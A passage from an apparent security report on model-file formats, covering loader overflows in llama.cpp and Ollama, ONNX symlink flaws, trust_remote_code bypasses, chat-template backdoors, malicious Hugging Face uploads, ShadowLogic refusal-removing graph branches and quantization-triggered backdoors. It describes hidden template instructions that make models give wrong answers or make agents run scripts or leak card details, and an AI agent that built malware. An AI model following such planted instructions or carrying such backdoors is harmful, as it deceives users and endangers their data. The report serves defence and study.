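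In Safetensors, Rust's array checks would probably have turned the error into a crash. C and C++ do not make these checks by default.

A loader can prevent the error by dividing instead of multiplying, because the division cannot overflow. If r bytes remain in the file and each element takes s bytes, the loader should accept n elements only if n ≤ r ÷ s, rounded down. In the small file above, 24 bytes remain after the padding, so the limit is 24 ÷ 4 = 6 elements. The check also rejects a count that fits in the counter but is too large for the file.

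The loader should also check for overflow when it calculates n from the tensor's dimensions. Before multiplying the running total by the next dimension d, it should confirm that the total is at most (2⁶⁴ − 1) ÷ d, after handling a dimension of zero separately. It should check additions too, because adding padding to a size can also cause an overflow.

### Repeated repairs in llama.cpp

In January 2024, the security researcher Neil Archibald told llama.cpp's developers about several memory errors in the code that reads GGUF files. Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* records that patches arrived six days later.

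OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) describes a later flaw, a buffer overflow in the code that loads a model's vocabulary (the list of text fragments it can read and write). A month after that, OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) reported an integer overflow in the main function for reading GGUF files. This flaw, which had a severity score of 8.9 out of 10, could let a malicious file make the program read and write outside its buffer.

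The fix for CVE-2025-53630 was incomplete. In March 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) described another overflow in the same function, where the earlier fix "overlooked some areas". The loader again reserved too little memory, then wrote at least 528 bytes from the file past the end of the buffer. The developers fixed this in build b8146.

Twelve days later, GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) disclosed an overflow in the function that calculates a tensor's size in bytes. For certain dimensions, the function could return about 4 megabytes when the tensor needed exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), so the loader's size check used the wrong number. Build b7824 fixed this overflow but is older than b8146, so a user who upgraded only to b7824 still had the other flaw.

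Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), a message posted to a public mailing list on 15 May 2026, reported six more problems. It credits Hermes Agent, an AI agent from Nous Research, with finding them. According to the advisory, the most serious is that a file can set its own alignment and the loader enforces no upper limit. On a 32-bit system, adding a very large alignment to a position in the file can overflow and send the loader to the wrong place.

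The advisory also covers the Python code that reads GGUF files, which teams use to convert and inspect models. This code does not enforce the C++ loader's limit of four dimensions, so a false dimension count could make it try to read about 32 gigabytes.

Some of the advisory's ratings seem too high. The "critical" alignment problem mainly affects 32-bit systems, while most servers are 64-bit. The advisory says the loader could also jump past the end of the file on a 64-bit system, but reading there would normally fail instead of exposing other memory. It also says that existing code limits three of the six problems.

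The advisory came out on the day of the discovery. In the project's *Security Policy*, llama.cpp's volunteer maintainers ask researchers to report flaws privately and allow at least 90 days for a fix. They reject reports written entirely by AI.

In January 2026, the developer ngxson narrowed what the project considers a vulnerability (*security*, 2026). The policy now excludes attacks that only make the server unavailable, but it still covers the code that reads GGUF files. Under the policy, users should run untrusted models in a sandbox. Both CVE entries from March 2026 link to advisories on the project's GitHub page, so the developers apparently still treat memory corruption by a malicious file as a vulnerability.

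Tokarev and Itach, of the security company Cyera, had a harder time getting fixes. They began reporting flaws in July 2025 and say that the project closed several of their reports without fixing the problem. Five of the ten flaws that eventually received CVE numbers were still unpatched on 1 June 2026, so the researchers published their own patches.

Some of these flaws do not require a malicious model file. The two most severe involve an option that unloads an idle model to save memory. If a request arrives at the wrong moment, the server may keep using the model's vocabulary after freeing the memory that held it. In about one of every 100 attempts, Tokarev and Itach made the server read from an address they had supplied, but they stopped before running code. On Android, they ran code by exploiting a similar flaw in sample code that dozens of projects had copied. A team that makes all its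 own model files therefore still needs to update the runtime.

A CVE entry can appear long after the affected code was released. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026), published in September, describes a fault in the GGUF reader in builds up to b5693. That build came more than 2,000 builds before the fix for CVE-2026-33298. The number of entries published in a year is therefore a poor measure of how safe the current loader is.

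### The Ollama memory leak

Ollama lets people run language models on their own machines and share them over a network. A user can upload a GGUF file and ask the server to quantize the file's weights to fewer bits. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports that this feature could leak the server's memory in versions before 0.17.1. The flaw, CVE-2026-7482, has a severity score of 9.1.

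When quantizing a tensor, Ollama multiplied its dimensions to find the number of elements but did not check that the file contained that much data. If a file declared a million 16-bit numbers but contained only 1,000, the server would try to read 2 million bytes, although only the first 2,000 belonged to the model. The rest would come from nearby memory. The count does not overflow in this case, because a 64-bit counter can hold a million.

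Ollama then saved all the data it had read to the new model file as if it were weights. According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), this could include other users' messages and the server's environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys. An attacker could use Ollama's feature for publishing models to send the file to their own server. Ollama did not require a password by default.

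Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. The estimate does not show how many of them ran a vulnerable version or leaked anything. The fix compares the declared number of elements with the size of the data before quantization begins.

Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama shared a proposed fix on 25 February. The researcher warned that users would not know the update was urgent unless Ollama described it as a security fix. The CVE entry did not appear until 1 May.

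Another researcher, Jeremy Brown, had meanwhile found what appears to be the same flaw with help from AI. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) published it on 22 April as CVE-2026-5757. CERT/CC could not reach Ollama and told users that no patch was available, although Ollama had shared its fix with Cyera eight weeks earlier. The notice also warns that an attacker might take over the whole system, but Cyera demonstrated only a leak.

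### ONNX models that read outside their directory

Large ONNX models keep their weights in separate files. For each tensor stored this way, the ONNX file gives the name of the weights file (`location`), the position where the tensor starts (`offset`) and its size in bytes (`length`). The loader looks for the weights file in the model's directory.

A malicious model could give a location outside that directory. ONNX tried to block this, but an attacker could get around the checks with a symbolic link, or symlink, which is a file that redirects the computer to another file. The link can have a harmless name like `model.data` and be in the right directory but lead to a file somewhere else.

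Corgea's *onnx Vulnerable to Path Traversal via Symlink* explains the mistake behind CVE-2026-27489. The loader checked whether the path led to a regular file, but the function it used followed symlinks, so a link to a private regular file passed the check. An attacker could put the model and the link in a compressed archive and wait for someone to unpack it and load the model.

OSV's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) describes a very similar symlink flaw, with a severity score of 5.5. Intruder, a vulnerability-monitoring service, lists CVE-2026-27489 at 7.5 on the same scoring system. The higher score is for an attack over a network that requires no action from the victim, while the lower score is for one that requires the victim to open the file, which seems closer to the attack that Corgea describes.

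CVE-2026-34446 involves a hard link, which gives an existing file a second name. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026), a hard link looks exactly like a regular file, so a check for symlinks misses it.

In these attacks, the loader reads the private file's contents as weights. The attacker still needs a way to get those weights back. A website that converts uploaded models and returns the results could provide one, much as Ollama's publishing feature did.

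Saving a model could also be dangerous. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-49114* describes an attacker who can already write to the directory where someone else exports a model, and who puts a symlink there. The export then adds its data to the file the link points to, which could be the victim's list of remote login keys or scheduled commands. If the attacker could also control some of the exported data, they might be able to take over the victim's account.

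ONNX fixed all four flaws in version 1.21.0. According to ONNX's *External Data Security*, the loader now works out where a path really leads and rejects anything outside the model's directory. It also rejects files that have more than one name. An attacker might still swap the file after the check but before the loader opens it. On recent versions of Linux, ONNX prevents this by having the operating system refuse links as it opens the file.

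The loader also checks that offset + length does not exceed the size of the weights file. Without this check, a one-kilobyte file could make the program try to reserve petabytes of memory. These fixes apply to ONNX's own library, so a runtime that reads external data with its own code needs equivalent checks. GGUF mostly avoids the problem because its specification requires a model to work without external files.

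### Loader bugs compared with pickle

A pickle file that calls `exec` uses a documented feature. Python's developers cannot remove the ability to call functions without breaking many legitimate pickle files. By contrast, the flaws in llama.cpp, Ollama and ONNX, and the two in PyTorch's `weights_only` loader, were mistakes. A malicious file that relies on one of them should stop working once the user installs a complete fix.

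Memory errors are also usually harder to exploit. A pickle file with a call to `exec` can work unchanged on many machines, while an attack on a memory error often depends on the exact build of the program and its memory layout. Modern operating systems also load programs at random addresses to make such attacks harder. Tokarev and Itach would still have had to overcome this defence to run code on the server.

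The record for CVE-2026-33298 is consistent with this. When it was published in March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of a working demonstration but no attacks. On 26 October, GCVE listed a statistical forecast of about a 0.5% chance of attacks in the following 30 days. The forecast can't rule out an attack that nobody has noticed, or one aimed at a single company.

Many desktop and mobile applications include their own copy of llama.cpp, so patching one does not patch the others. The fix for CVE-2025-53630 was incomplete, so even users who updated promptly remained exposed. Converting from pickle to GGUF is still a large improvement, but the team then has to track which llama.cpp build each application contains.

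### Memory-safe languages

Languages such as Rust and Go check each array access and stop the program if the access is out of bounds. A loader written in such a language would probably have crashed on the malformed files that corrupted memory in llama.cpp.

Ollama is written mostly in Go, whose `unsafe` package lets programmers bypass the language's memory-safety checks. Cyera found that Ollama used the package in only one place, which was where the leak occurred. A team reviewing a loader written in a memory-safe language should therefore start with any code that bypasses such checks.

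Crashes are still a problem for a public server. VulnCheck's *Ollama Remote Denial of Service via Attacker-Controlled Allocation in GGUF Metadata Parser* describes a file under one kilobyte that can crash the whole Ollama server. The file declares enormous lengths, and Go stops the program when the loader tries to reserve that much memory. The loader needs to compare each length with the remaining file size, just as it would in C++.

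Memory safety also doesn't protect against misleading file paths. The ONNX function that followed links when saving was written in Python, which checks array accesses too. And a memory-safe loader protects only the loading step, because most runtimes do the model's calculations in C++.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means automatically feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for failures. For a GGUF loader, a fuzzer might start with a valid file and change its counts, lengths and positions. Developers usually combine fuzzing with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. Without such a tool, a leak like Ollama's might go unnoticed because the program keeps running and produces a normal-looking file.

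A fuzzer may run for weeks without trying the combination of dimensions that causes an overflow. Developers can improve the odds by setting it to favour numbers near powers of two. A fuzzer that loads one file at a time would also have missed the idle-server flaws, because they need more than a bad file. Tokarev and Itach found them by reading the code and working out what would happen if two tasks ran at once.

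### Running the loader without secrets or network access

Since some flaws will remain, a team should also limit what a compromised loader can reach. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* applies the browser's "rule of 2" to models. The rule says code should combine no more than two of untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privileges. A C++ loader that opens an untrusted model already has the first two, so it should run in a sandbox with few privileges.

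The team can load the model in a separate process that can read the model file but not other private files. The process should have no passwords or keys in its environment, no network connection and a limit on its memory use. If Ollama had quantized each upload in a process like this, the malicious file could not have exposed other users' messages, and the process could not have sent data to an attacker. The ONNX link attacks could not have read other private files from such a process either.

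The process that answers users is harder to isolate because it has to receive their messages and return its answers. A bug that leaks its memory contents could still expose those messages. A team can reduce the damage by giving each customer a separate process and letting it communicate only with the program that relays messages to and from users.

The program that receives the loader's output must also treat it as untrusted. The Chromium project warns that an attacker who controls any of a model's input may control all of its output. It recommends returning only simple types, such as an array of numbers, or processing the output in another sandbox. If the receiving program accepts an array's declared length without checking it, a compromised loader could use the same kind of memory error to attack a more privileged process.

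## Settings, templates and code shipped beside the weights

The publisher of a language model usually supplies a configuration, a tokenizer and a chat template along with the weights. The configuration gives the model's structure and sizes, and the tokenizer splits text into the numbered fragments, called tokens, that the model processes. Some models also come with Python files that define their structure, because the standard libraries don't include it.

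Converting the weights leaves most of this material in place:

| Item | After conversion to Safetensors | After conversion to GGUF |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Separate file, `config.json` | Metadata inside the model file |
| Tokenizer | Separate files | Metadata inside the model file |
| Chat template | Separate file, usually `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja` | Metadata entry `tokenizer.chat_template` |
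| Python files | Stay in the repository, and some models won't load without them | Left out, because the runtime uses its own code |

GGUF removes the publisher's Python code but keeps the template. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a large survey of GGUF models, found templates in nearly all of them.

Settings can change what a model does even when they contain no code. PyPI's *c4nary*, the page for a tool that checks model files, gives two examples. An attacker could give the tokenizer an extra token that resembles one of the markers showing who is speaking. The configuration can also list tokens the model is not allowed to produce, and an attacker could use this list to block the words the model needs to refuse a request.

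### The trust_remote_code setting

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, an entry in `config.json` can point to Python files in the model's repository. Transformers runs those files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio, has the same setting. If the setting is off, loading stops with an error message that includes a link to the code and a suggestion to read it. If it is on, the library runs the code without checking whether it is safe.

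In November 2026, JFrog found a fake model that relied on the `trust_remote_code` setting. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report. A new account had published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", whose `config.json` pointed to the attacker's Python files. If a user loaded the model with the setting on, a program collected passwords and access keys from the machine before the library read any weights. It then uploaded these credentials to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, a site that such a machine contacts anyway.

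The attacker had put the same program in two pickle files and also tried to run code through the chat template. PyTorch's `weights_only` default blocks the pickle files, and the sandbox Transformers uses for templates blocks the template attack. On an up-to-date machine running Transformers, the attack could therefore work only if the user allowed remote code.

JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the program on its own machine and published its own API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model with no weights. It had no pickle file for a scanner to examine, and Hugging Face's site showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

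Some attackers ask people to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and included a script called `loader.py`. Running the script installed password-stealing software on Windows, and a safer format for the weights would not have prevented this. The repository had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

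### Failures of the setting in 2026

Several flaws let a repository get around `trust_remote_code`, including when the user had left it off:

| Flaw | What went wrong | Could the attacker's code run? | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusers, CVE-2026-44827 | The loader accepted a code file that the check had missed | Yes | 0.38.0 |
| Diffusers, CVE-2026-45804 | The repository could change between the check and the full download | Yes, with the right timing | 0.38.0 |
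| Diffusers, CVE-2026-44513 | The check missed code in local folders and in a second repository | Yes | 0.38.0 |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-4372 | A configuration entry could make the library download and run a package | Yes, if the user had an optional package | 5.3.0 |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-5241 | A model's configuration could override the user's setting | Yes | 5.5.0 |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-80047 | The library saved remote code to disk before asking for consent | Not through this flaw alone | 5.17.0 |

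*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces the Diffusers flaws to one design mistake. Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading the model, then separately worked out which files to load without repeating the check. An attacker only had to make the second step find code that the first had missed.

For CVE-2026-45804, the attacker had about 0.3 seconds to change the repository. Hitting one chosen victim would be very difficult, but the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly add malicious code and quickly remove it until some downloads fell within that window. Hugging Face fixed all three CVEs by moving the check to the point where Diffusers loads the code. It released the fix on 30 April 2026, six weeks after Zaban and Shani reported the first two.

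The flaw with local folders matters for conversion because a team may download a repository, look through it and then load it from disk. Transformers had a similar flaw, running custom text-generation code from local folders without requiring the user's permission. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* extended the `trust_remote_code` setting to that code.

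CVE-2026-4372 was a flaw in Transformers that let an ordinary-looking setting in `config.json` trigger code. Transformers copied every entry in the file into its own settings, including some meant only for internal use. One of these could name a repository of code for speeding up GPU calculations, which Transformers downloaded and ran even with `trust_remote_code` off. The flaw existed for about six months, and the attack also required the optional `kernels` package.

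Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* counts about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions during those months. The `kernels` package was downloaded only about 1.7 million times, which better indicates how many machines were exposed, although automated systems probably account for much of both figures. Pluto Security notes that the package is common on GPU servers, which often hold valuable passwords and keys.

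NVD's *CVE-2026-5241* describes a flaw in the code for LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. The flaw let a value in the model's configuration override the user's choice about whether to allow code to run. An attacker could therefore publish a model with that permission already turned on.

The last flaw, described in CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk*, was that Transformers downloaded a repository's custom text-generation code and saved it in a local cache before asking for consent. If the user refused, the code did not run, but the file stayed on the disk. CERT/CC warns that a later load of a trusted model might run the leftover file if it used the same cache location.

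When CERT/CC first published that note on 1 September 2026, it listed versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected and said there was no patch. It later changed the range to 4.57.0 to 5.16.1. Someone using version 5.10 who read only the original note would have wrongly thought they were safe.

### How a chat template can hide instructions

Most chat templates are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions, loops and ways to edit text. In versions of llama-cpp-python before 0.2.72, a malicious template in a GGUF file could run Python code on the user's machine. JFrog describes this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, as the only publicly known case of its kind. Runtimes written in C++, such as llama.cpp, use a restricted template engine without Python, so the same attack does not work on them.

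A restricted engine must still allow the template to produce the text that the model reads. Suppose a company runs a question-answering service with a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, to give short and accurate answers. When a user sends a question, the template joins it to the system prompt and adds markers showing where each begins. The user sees only the question and the reply.

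An attacker can add a condition to the template. If the question contains the phrase "please answer precisely", the template inserts, before the company's system prompt, an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. The model treats it as authoritative because it arrives as a system instruction.

Let T(m) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation m, p the attacker's instruction and t the trigger phrase. The altered template T′ then works like this:

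- T′(m) = p + T(m) if the user's latest message contains t
- T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

Without the trigger phrase, the model receives the same text as before. A team could test the model on thousands of questions and find nothing wrong if none of them contained the phrase. Comparing the weights with the original would not reveal the attack, because the attacker has not changed them. Filters that look for malicious instructions in users' messages or retrieved documents would miss this one, because it comes from the template.

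Pillar Security described this attack in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (July 2025). A separate study, *BadTemplate* (2026), places the backdoor instruction after the system prompt instead of before it.

### Tests on 18 models

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably models follow such instructions. They tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, which combined a clean or altered template with the trigger present or absent. The altered template contained an instruction to make subtle errors when the trigger appeared.

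| Model family | Correct with the clean template and no trigger | Correct with the altered template and the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen | 91.4% | 25.3% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Aya Expanse | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Phi | 88.6% | 19.5% |
| Average | 89.6% | 14.8% |

Neither the trigger nor the altered template made much difference on its own. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model correctly said the priesthood under normal conditions but said medicine when the backdoor was active.

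In another test, the template told models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. On average, they did so in 90% of replies when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. No model produced the address unless both the backdoor and the trigger were present.

Fogel and colleagues also ran the attack in four runtimes: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates in the other three differed from those in llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. The abstract says the results hold "across eighteen models from seven families and four inference engines", but the comparison between runtimes used only three models, all with 7 or 8 billion weights. The general result is still plausible because each runtime applies the template before running the model.

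The consequences can be worse when the model acts as an agent that can use tools such as a browser or a command line. In one demonstration, an agent bought items from a mock online shop, and the trigger was card fields appearing at checkout. In all four trials that reached checkout, the agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials on tasks without a checkout, it sent nothing.

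Results on two standard sets of agent tasks were more mixed. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 61% of triggered attempts with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen often focused on the user's task or reached its output limit while still reasoning, so its lower rate is not evidence that it detected the attack.

Fogel and colleagues say the attack bypassed every defence they tested, but on the other set, Agent Security Bench, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%. With that defence, the agent could no longer complete any ordinary task, so nobody would use it in practice. The other defences had little effect on Mistral-8B.

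The researchers uploaded several altered GGUF models to Hugging Face and report that its automatic scans raised no warnings. They later removed the models. The scanners looked for known malware and unsafe pickle files, but the altered template contained only ordinary text and conditions.

### The Malspark scan

Attackers were using the method on Hugging Face by November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan by the Malspark project of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site. The scan found five malicious GGUF models, published by two accounts, which together had 2,428 downloads by 27 November.

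An account called timdedid had published three of them. When a user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for any agent able to run commands to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the program that the script was meant to fetch or run next.

The other account, Mir2k, combined the template with a program hidden inside the model file. A GGUF runtime reads the parts that the header and tensor table describe, and ignores anything after the last tensor. In the 152-byte example from the previous section, the final weight ends at byte 151, so an attacker could add a program of any size starting at byte 152, and the model would load and answer as before.

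Mir2k hid an 11.47-megabyte Windows program this way. The program let the attacker control the victim's computer and steal browser passwords. In one model, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, Mir2k compressed the program so that it no longer had the byte patterns scanners look for.

The hidden program could not start itself. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Mir2k first uploaded the models with clean templates. A review of the templates on the day of upload would have found nothing malicious. On 26 November, the account replaced them with templates containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command. If a user copied that command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, it extracted the program from the model file and ran it.

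Safetensors blocks this way of hiding a program, because its loader rejects any data after the last tensor. The template part of the attack works just as well with Safetensors models, since the template is in a separate file.

Düzgün counts downloads as victims in the report's title, which is wrong because Hugging Face counts downloads and not people, as the report itself says. Loading the files also did no harm by itself. The user had to run the printed command or give an agent permission to run commands. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the program without the instruction that activated it. The number of infected machines is unknown.

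Five is a minimum, as was the earlier count of 91 malicious models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face disabled all five models, by which time the download count had reached 2,807. A copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama's public library on 28 November.

### Defences

Teams should leave `trust_remote_code` off and keep the libraries updated, since the setting has failed several times. If a model cannot load without its own Python code, someone should read that code and pin the repository by always requesting one exact version. Zaban and Shani found that Transformers could check one version of a repository and then run code from a newer one, even after the user had approved the original. Pinning prevents this. Users who had pinned Mir2k's first upload would also have avoided its later templates, but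 they would still have had the hidden program.

A team can check a GGUF template by comparing it line by line with the original developer's version, and Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. Many organisations change templates for legitimate reasons, so a difference is a reason to read the template but doesn't prove an attack. A hosting site may be able to manage this reading. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, so it could review each template once and apply the result to every copy.

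Comparing the text that two templates produce is less reliable. PyPI's *ggufdoctor* describes a tool that runs a GGUF template on a fixed set of conversations and compares the output with that of the source model's template. This works well for finding conversion mistakes, but it can miss a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger.

Fogel and colleagues also propose scanning for templates that add a system instruction when a user's message contains a particular phrase. An attacker could disguise the phrase, for example by encoding it. Mir2k's instruction applied to every answer, so its template did not need a trigger phrase. Giving the runtime a reviewed template to use instead of the embedded one is safer, and llama.cpp allows this with the `--chat-template-file` option.

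A team can remove hidden data by rebuilding the file from its declared parts. The rebuilding program reads the header and the tensor table, then copies only the listed tensors and the approved settings into a new file. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, does this without changing the weights. Rebuilding removes a program stored after the last tensor, but the team must still replace a malicious template, because a template is one of the declared parts.

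A team can avoid many of these problems by making its own GGUF file from the developer's Safetensors release and template, so that it does not have to trust a file converted by a volunteer. According to Fogel and colleagues, developers usually release only the full-precision weights, and volunteers produce most of the quantized GGUF files that people use.

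## Backdoors that conversion keeps or brings out

An accurate converter also copies any backdoor, such as the one that made the earlier picture classifier label every image with a small white square as "cat". Apart from accidental converter errors, the converted model gives nearly the same scores as the original for every picture. The original gives "cat" the highest score for pictures with the square, so the converted model does too. The converter has no information about which outputs the developer wanted.

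In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether an existing backdoor attack called BELT survives compilation, which translates a model into faster code for particular hardware. They put the backdoor into six image models and compiled each one with three compilers for both ordinary processors and GPUs, making 36 combinations. The trigger still worked on more than 99.8% of pictures in 35 combinations and on about 97% in the other.

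Conversion can also switch on a backdoor that was inactive in the original, either when someone quantizes the model or when someone compiles it.

### Backdoors in the weights and in the structure

An attacker can put a backdoor in a model's weights by training it on altered examples, such as pictures with a white square and the label "cat". This leaves the model's layers and operators unchanged. An architectural backdoor adds a part to the model's structure, such as a path that checks the input for a trigger and then changes a later calculation.

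The file format determines which kinds of backdoor a model file can carry. A Safetensors file can carry only a backdoor in the weights, although the Python code supplied with it could contain an architectural one. A GGUF runtime uses its own built-in model structures, so a publisher can't use the file to add an architectural backdoor. An ONNX file can carry both kinds.

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, introduced backdoors that survive retraining because they are part of the structure. Their trigger was a checkerboard of three by three pixels in one corner of the picture. They compared their backdoor with two earlier attacks on the weights, using a network called VGG-11 and a standard set of small pictures in ten categories:

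| Attack | Location of the backdoor | Accuracy on normal pictures | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | Weights, through altered training data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | Weights, edited after training | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | Structure | 80.2% | 10.0% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the architectural backdoor made the model useless whenever the trigger appeared. It lowered normal accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. For each attack, the researchers trained 50 models and reported the one that worked best for the attacker.

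The attacks differed much more once a user trained the model further. Bober-Irizar and colleagues continued training models that recognised German traffic signs on Belgian signs. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data, the BadNets one faded slowly, and the architectural one remained.

They then discarded all the weights and trained the same structures from scratch on photographs of 12 celebrities. Only the architectural backdoor survived, because the path that detected its trigger contained no learned weights. In one example, the model identified everyone as Will Smith when the trigger was present.

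This attack could make the model give a wrong answer, but the attacker could not choose which one. The experiments used small images and fairly simple networks. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, cites a later test by Langford and others on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. After complete retraining, an architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for BadNets.

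Architectural backdoors can also leak data. A server often processes several users' requests together as a batch. Childress and colleagues describe work by Küchler and others in which a changed model structure copied information from one user's request into another user's result. Küchler and others also found 269 real ONNX models that leaked data this way by accident, because a misused quantization operator shared information across the batch. Standard operators can therefore leak data between users even without network access.

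### ShadowLogic

An attacker can also add a branch to a model that someone else designed and trained. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) did this to ONNX versions of two small language models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, and left the learned weights almost unchanged.

Phi-3 and Llama normally refuse harmful requests. The added nodes check the user's message for a secret phrase. If the phrase is present, they shift the numbers inside the model in a direction that makes it less likely to refuse. On AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and from 0% to 70% for Llama.

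The extra nodes increased response time by 1.2%, or about 5 milliseconds. Schulz and colleagues report that ordinary answers looked the same as before, but they did not run an accuracy benchmark or test whether the backdoor survives further training. A large loss of accuracy seems unlikely, because the added branch passes the original numbers through unchanged when the phrase is absent.

People who run an open model on their own computers may have other ways to remove its refusals, so they gain little from this backdoor. The backdoor matters more to a company that runs a public chatbot from a tampered file, because anyone who knows the phrase could get past the safeguards. Schulz and colleagues also cite an earlier demonstration in which a trigger made Phi-3 mini produce a fixed phrase, and another in which an image model stopped recognising a particular person.

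ShadowLogic does not need custom operators or access to the server's files, so ONNX's restrictions on what a graph can access do not stop it.

### Comparing a graph with a trusted reference

A backdoor that adds a branch to the network is visible in the model file, at least in principle. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any model with a direct path from input to output that has no learned weights, since their backdoor needs one. They did not test this defence, and they expect such paths to be harder to spot by eye in networks designed by software, which are often irregular.

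People may also miss much simpler additions. Childress and colleagues report that only 37% of professional reviewers in a user study by Langford and others noticed a part that had been added to a network.

Scanners can search for suspicious branches, but legitimate models also have branches, including those that PyTorch's `torch.cond` creates. Protect AI's scanner has flagged public ONNX models, including one called SoccerTwos, as containing architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues call these findings "confirmed" in one part of their survey, but they note elsewhere that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the branches, so "suspicious" is the better description.

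It is more reliable to compare the graph with a trusted reference, such as one the team exported itself from the developer's original code. If a downloaded copy of the earlier three-node ONNX graph had a fourth node that read the input x and changed the output y, the comparison would show it. The reviewer would then only have to explain the difference, which is easier than judging the whole graph.

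Schulz and colleagues propose automating this comparison whenever a company redeploys a model. They also recommend a public registry of graph hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the graph. They tested neither proposal.

Harmless changes would cause many false alarms. Exporters can use different operators for the same layer, such as Gemm instead of MatMul and Add, which gives the graphs different hashes. A comparison tool can accept known substitutions, but each new version of an exporter may introduce more. An attacker could also spread a backdoor across many small changes that look like these substitutions.

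The reference must also be clean. If the original developer put the backdoor in the published structure, both graphs will contain it and the comparison won't detect it. The tool has to compare the stored numbers as well as the operators, because an attacker can change a model's behaviour by editing its weights.

Even then, the comparison shows only that the copy matches the reference. If the reference's weights already contained a backdoor, the graph may look ordinary. Childress and colleagues cite theoretical work by Goldwasser and others showing that an attacker can plant some of these backdoors so that the weights are computationally indistinguishable from clean ones, even to someone who can inspect the whole model.

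### How rounding can activate a backdoor

A quantized model can be harmful even if the original is harmless and the quantization software works correctly. Quantization rounds a model's weights, so many different originals can have the same quantized version. For example, with a rounding step of 0.1, weights of 0.12 and 0.14 both become 0.1.

Suppose a very simple model has two weights, a and b, and refuses a dangerous request only if a − b is greater than 0.05:

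| Model | a | b | a − b | Response to the dangerous request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful original | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 | Complies |
| Harmless original | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.08 | Refuses |
| Quantized version of either | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Complies |

An attacker can publish a model that refuses harmful requests in its original form but complies with them once someone quantizes it, so testing the original won't reveal the problem. Even a team that makes its own GGUF file is exposed if the publisher of the original is malicious.

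The attacker has to predict how users will quantize the model. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes outsiders, who can target only common default methods, from insiders who know the exact method a company uses. Both attacks work only if the company tests the model at full precision and quantizes it afterwards.

### Attacks on quantized language models

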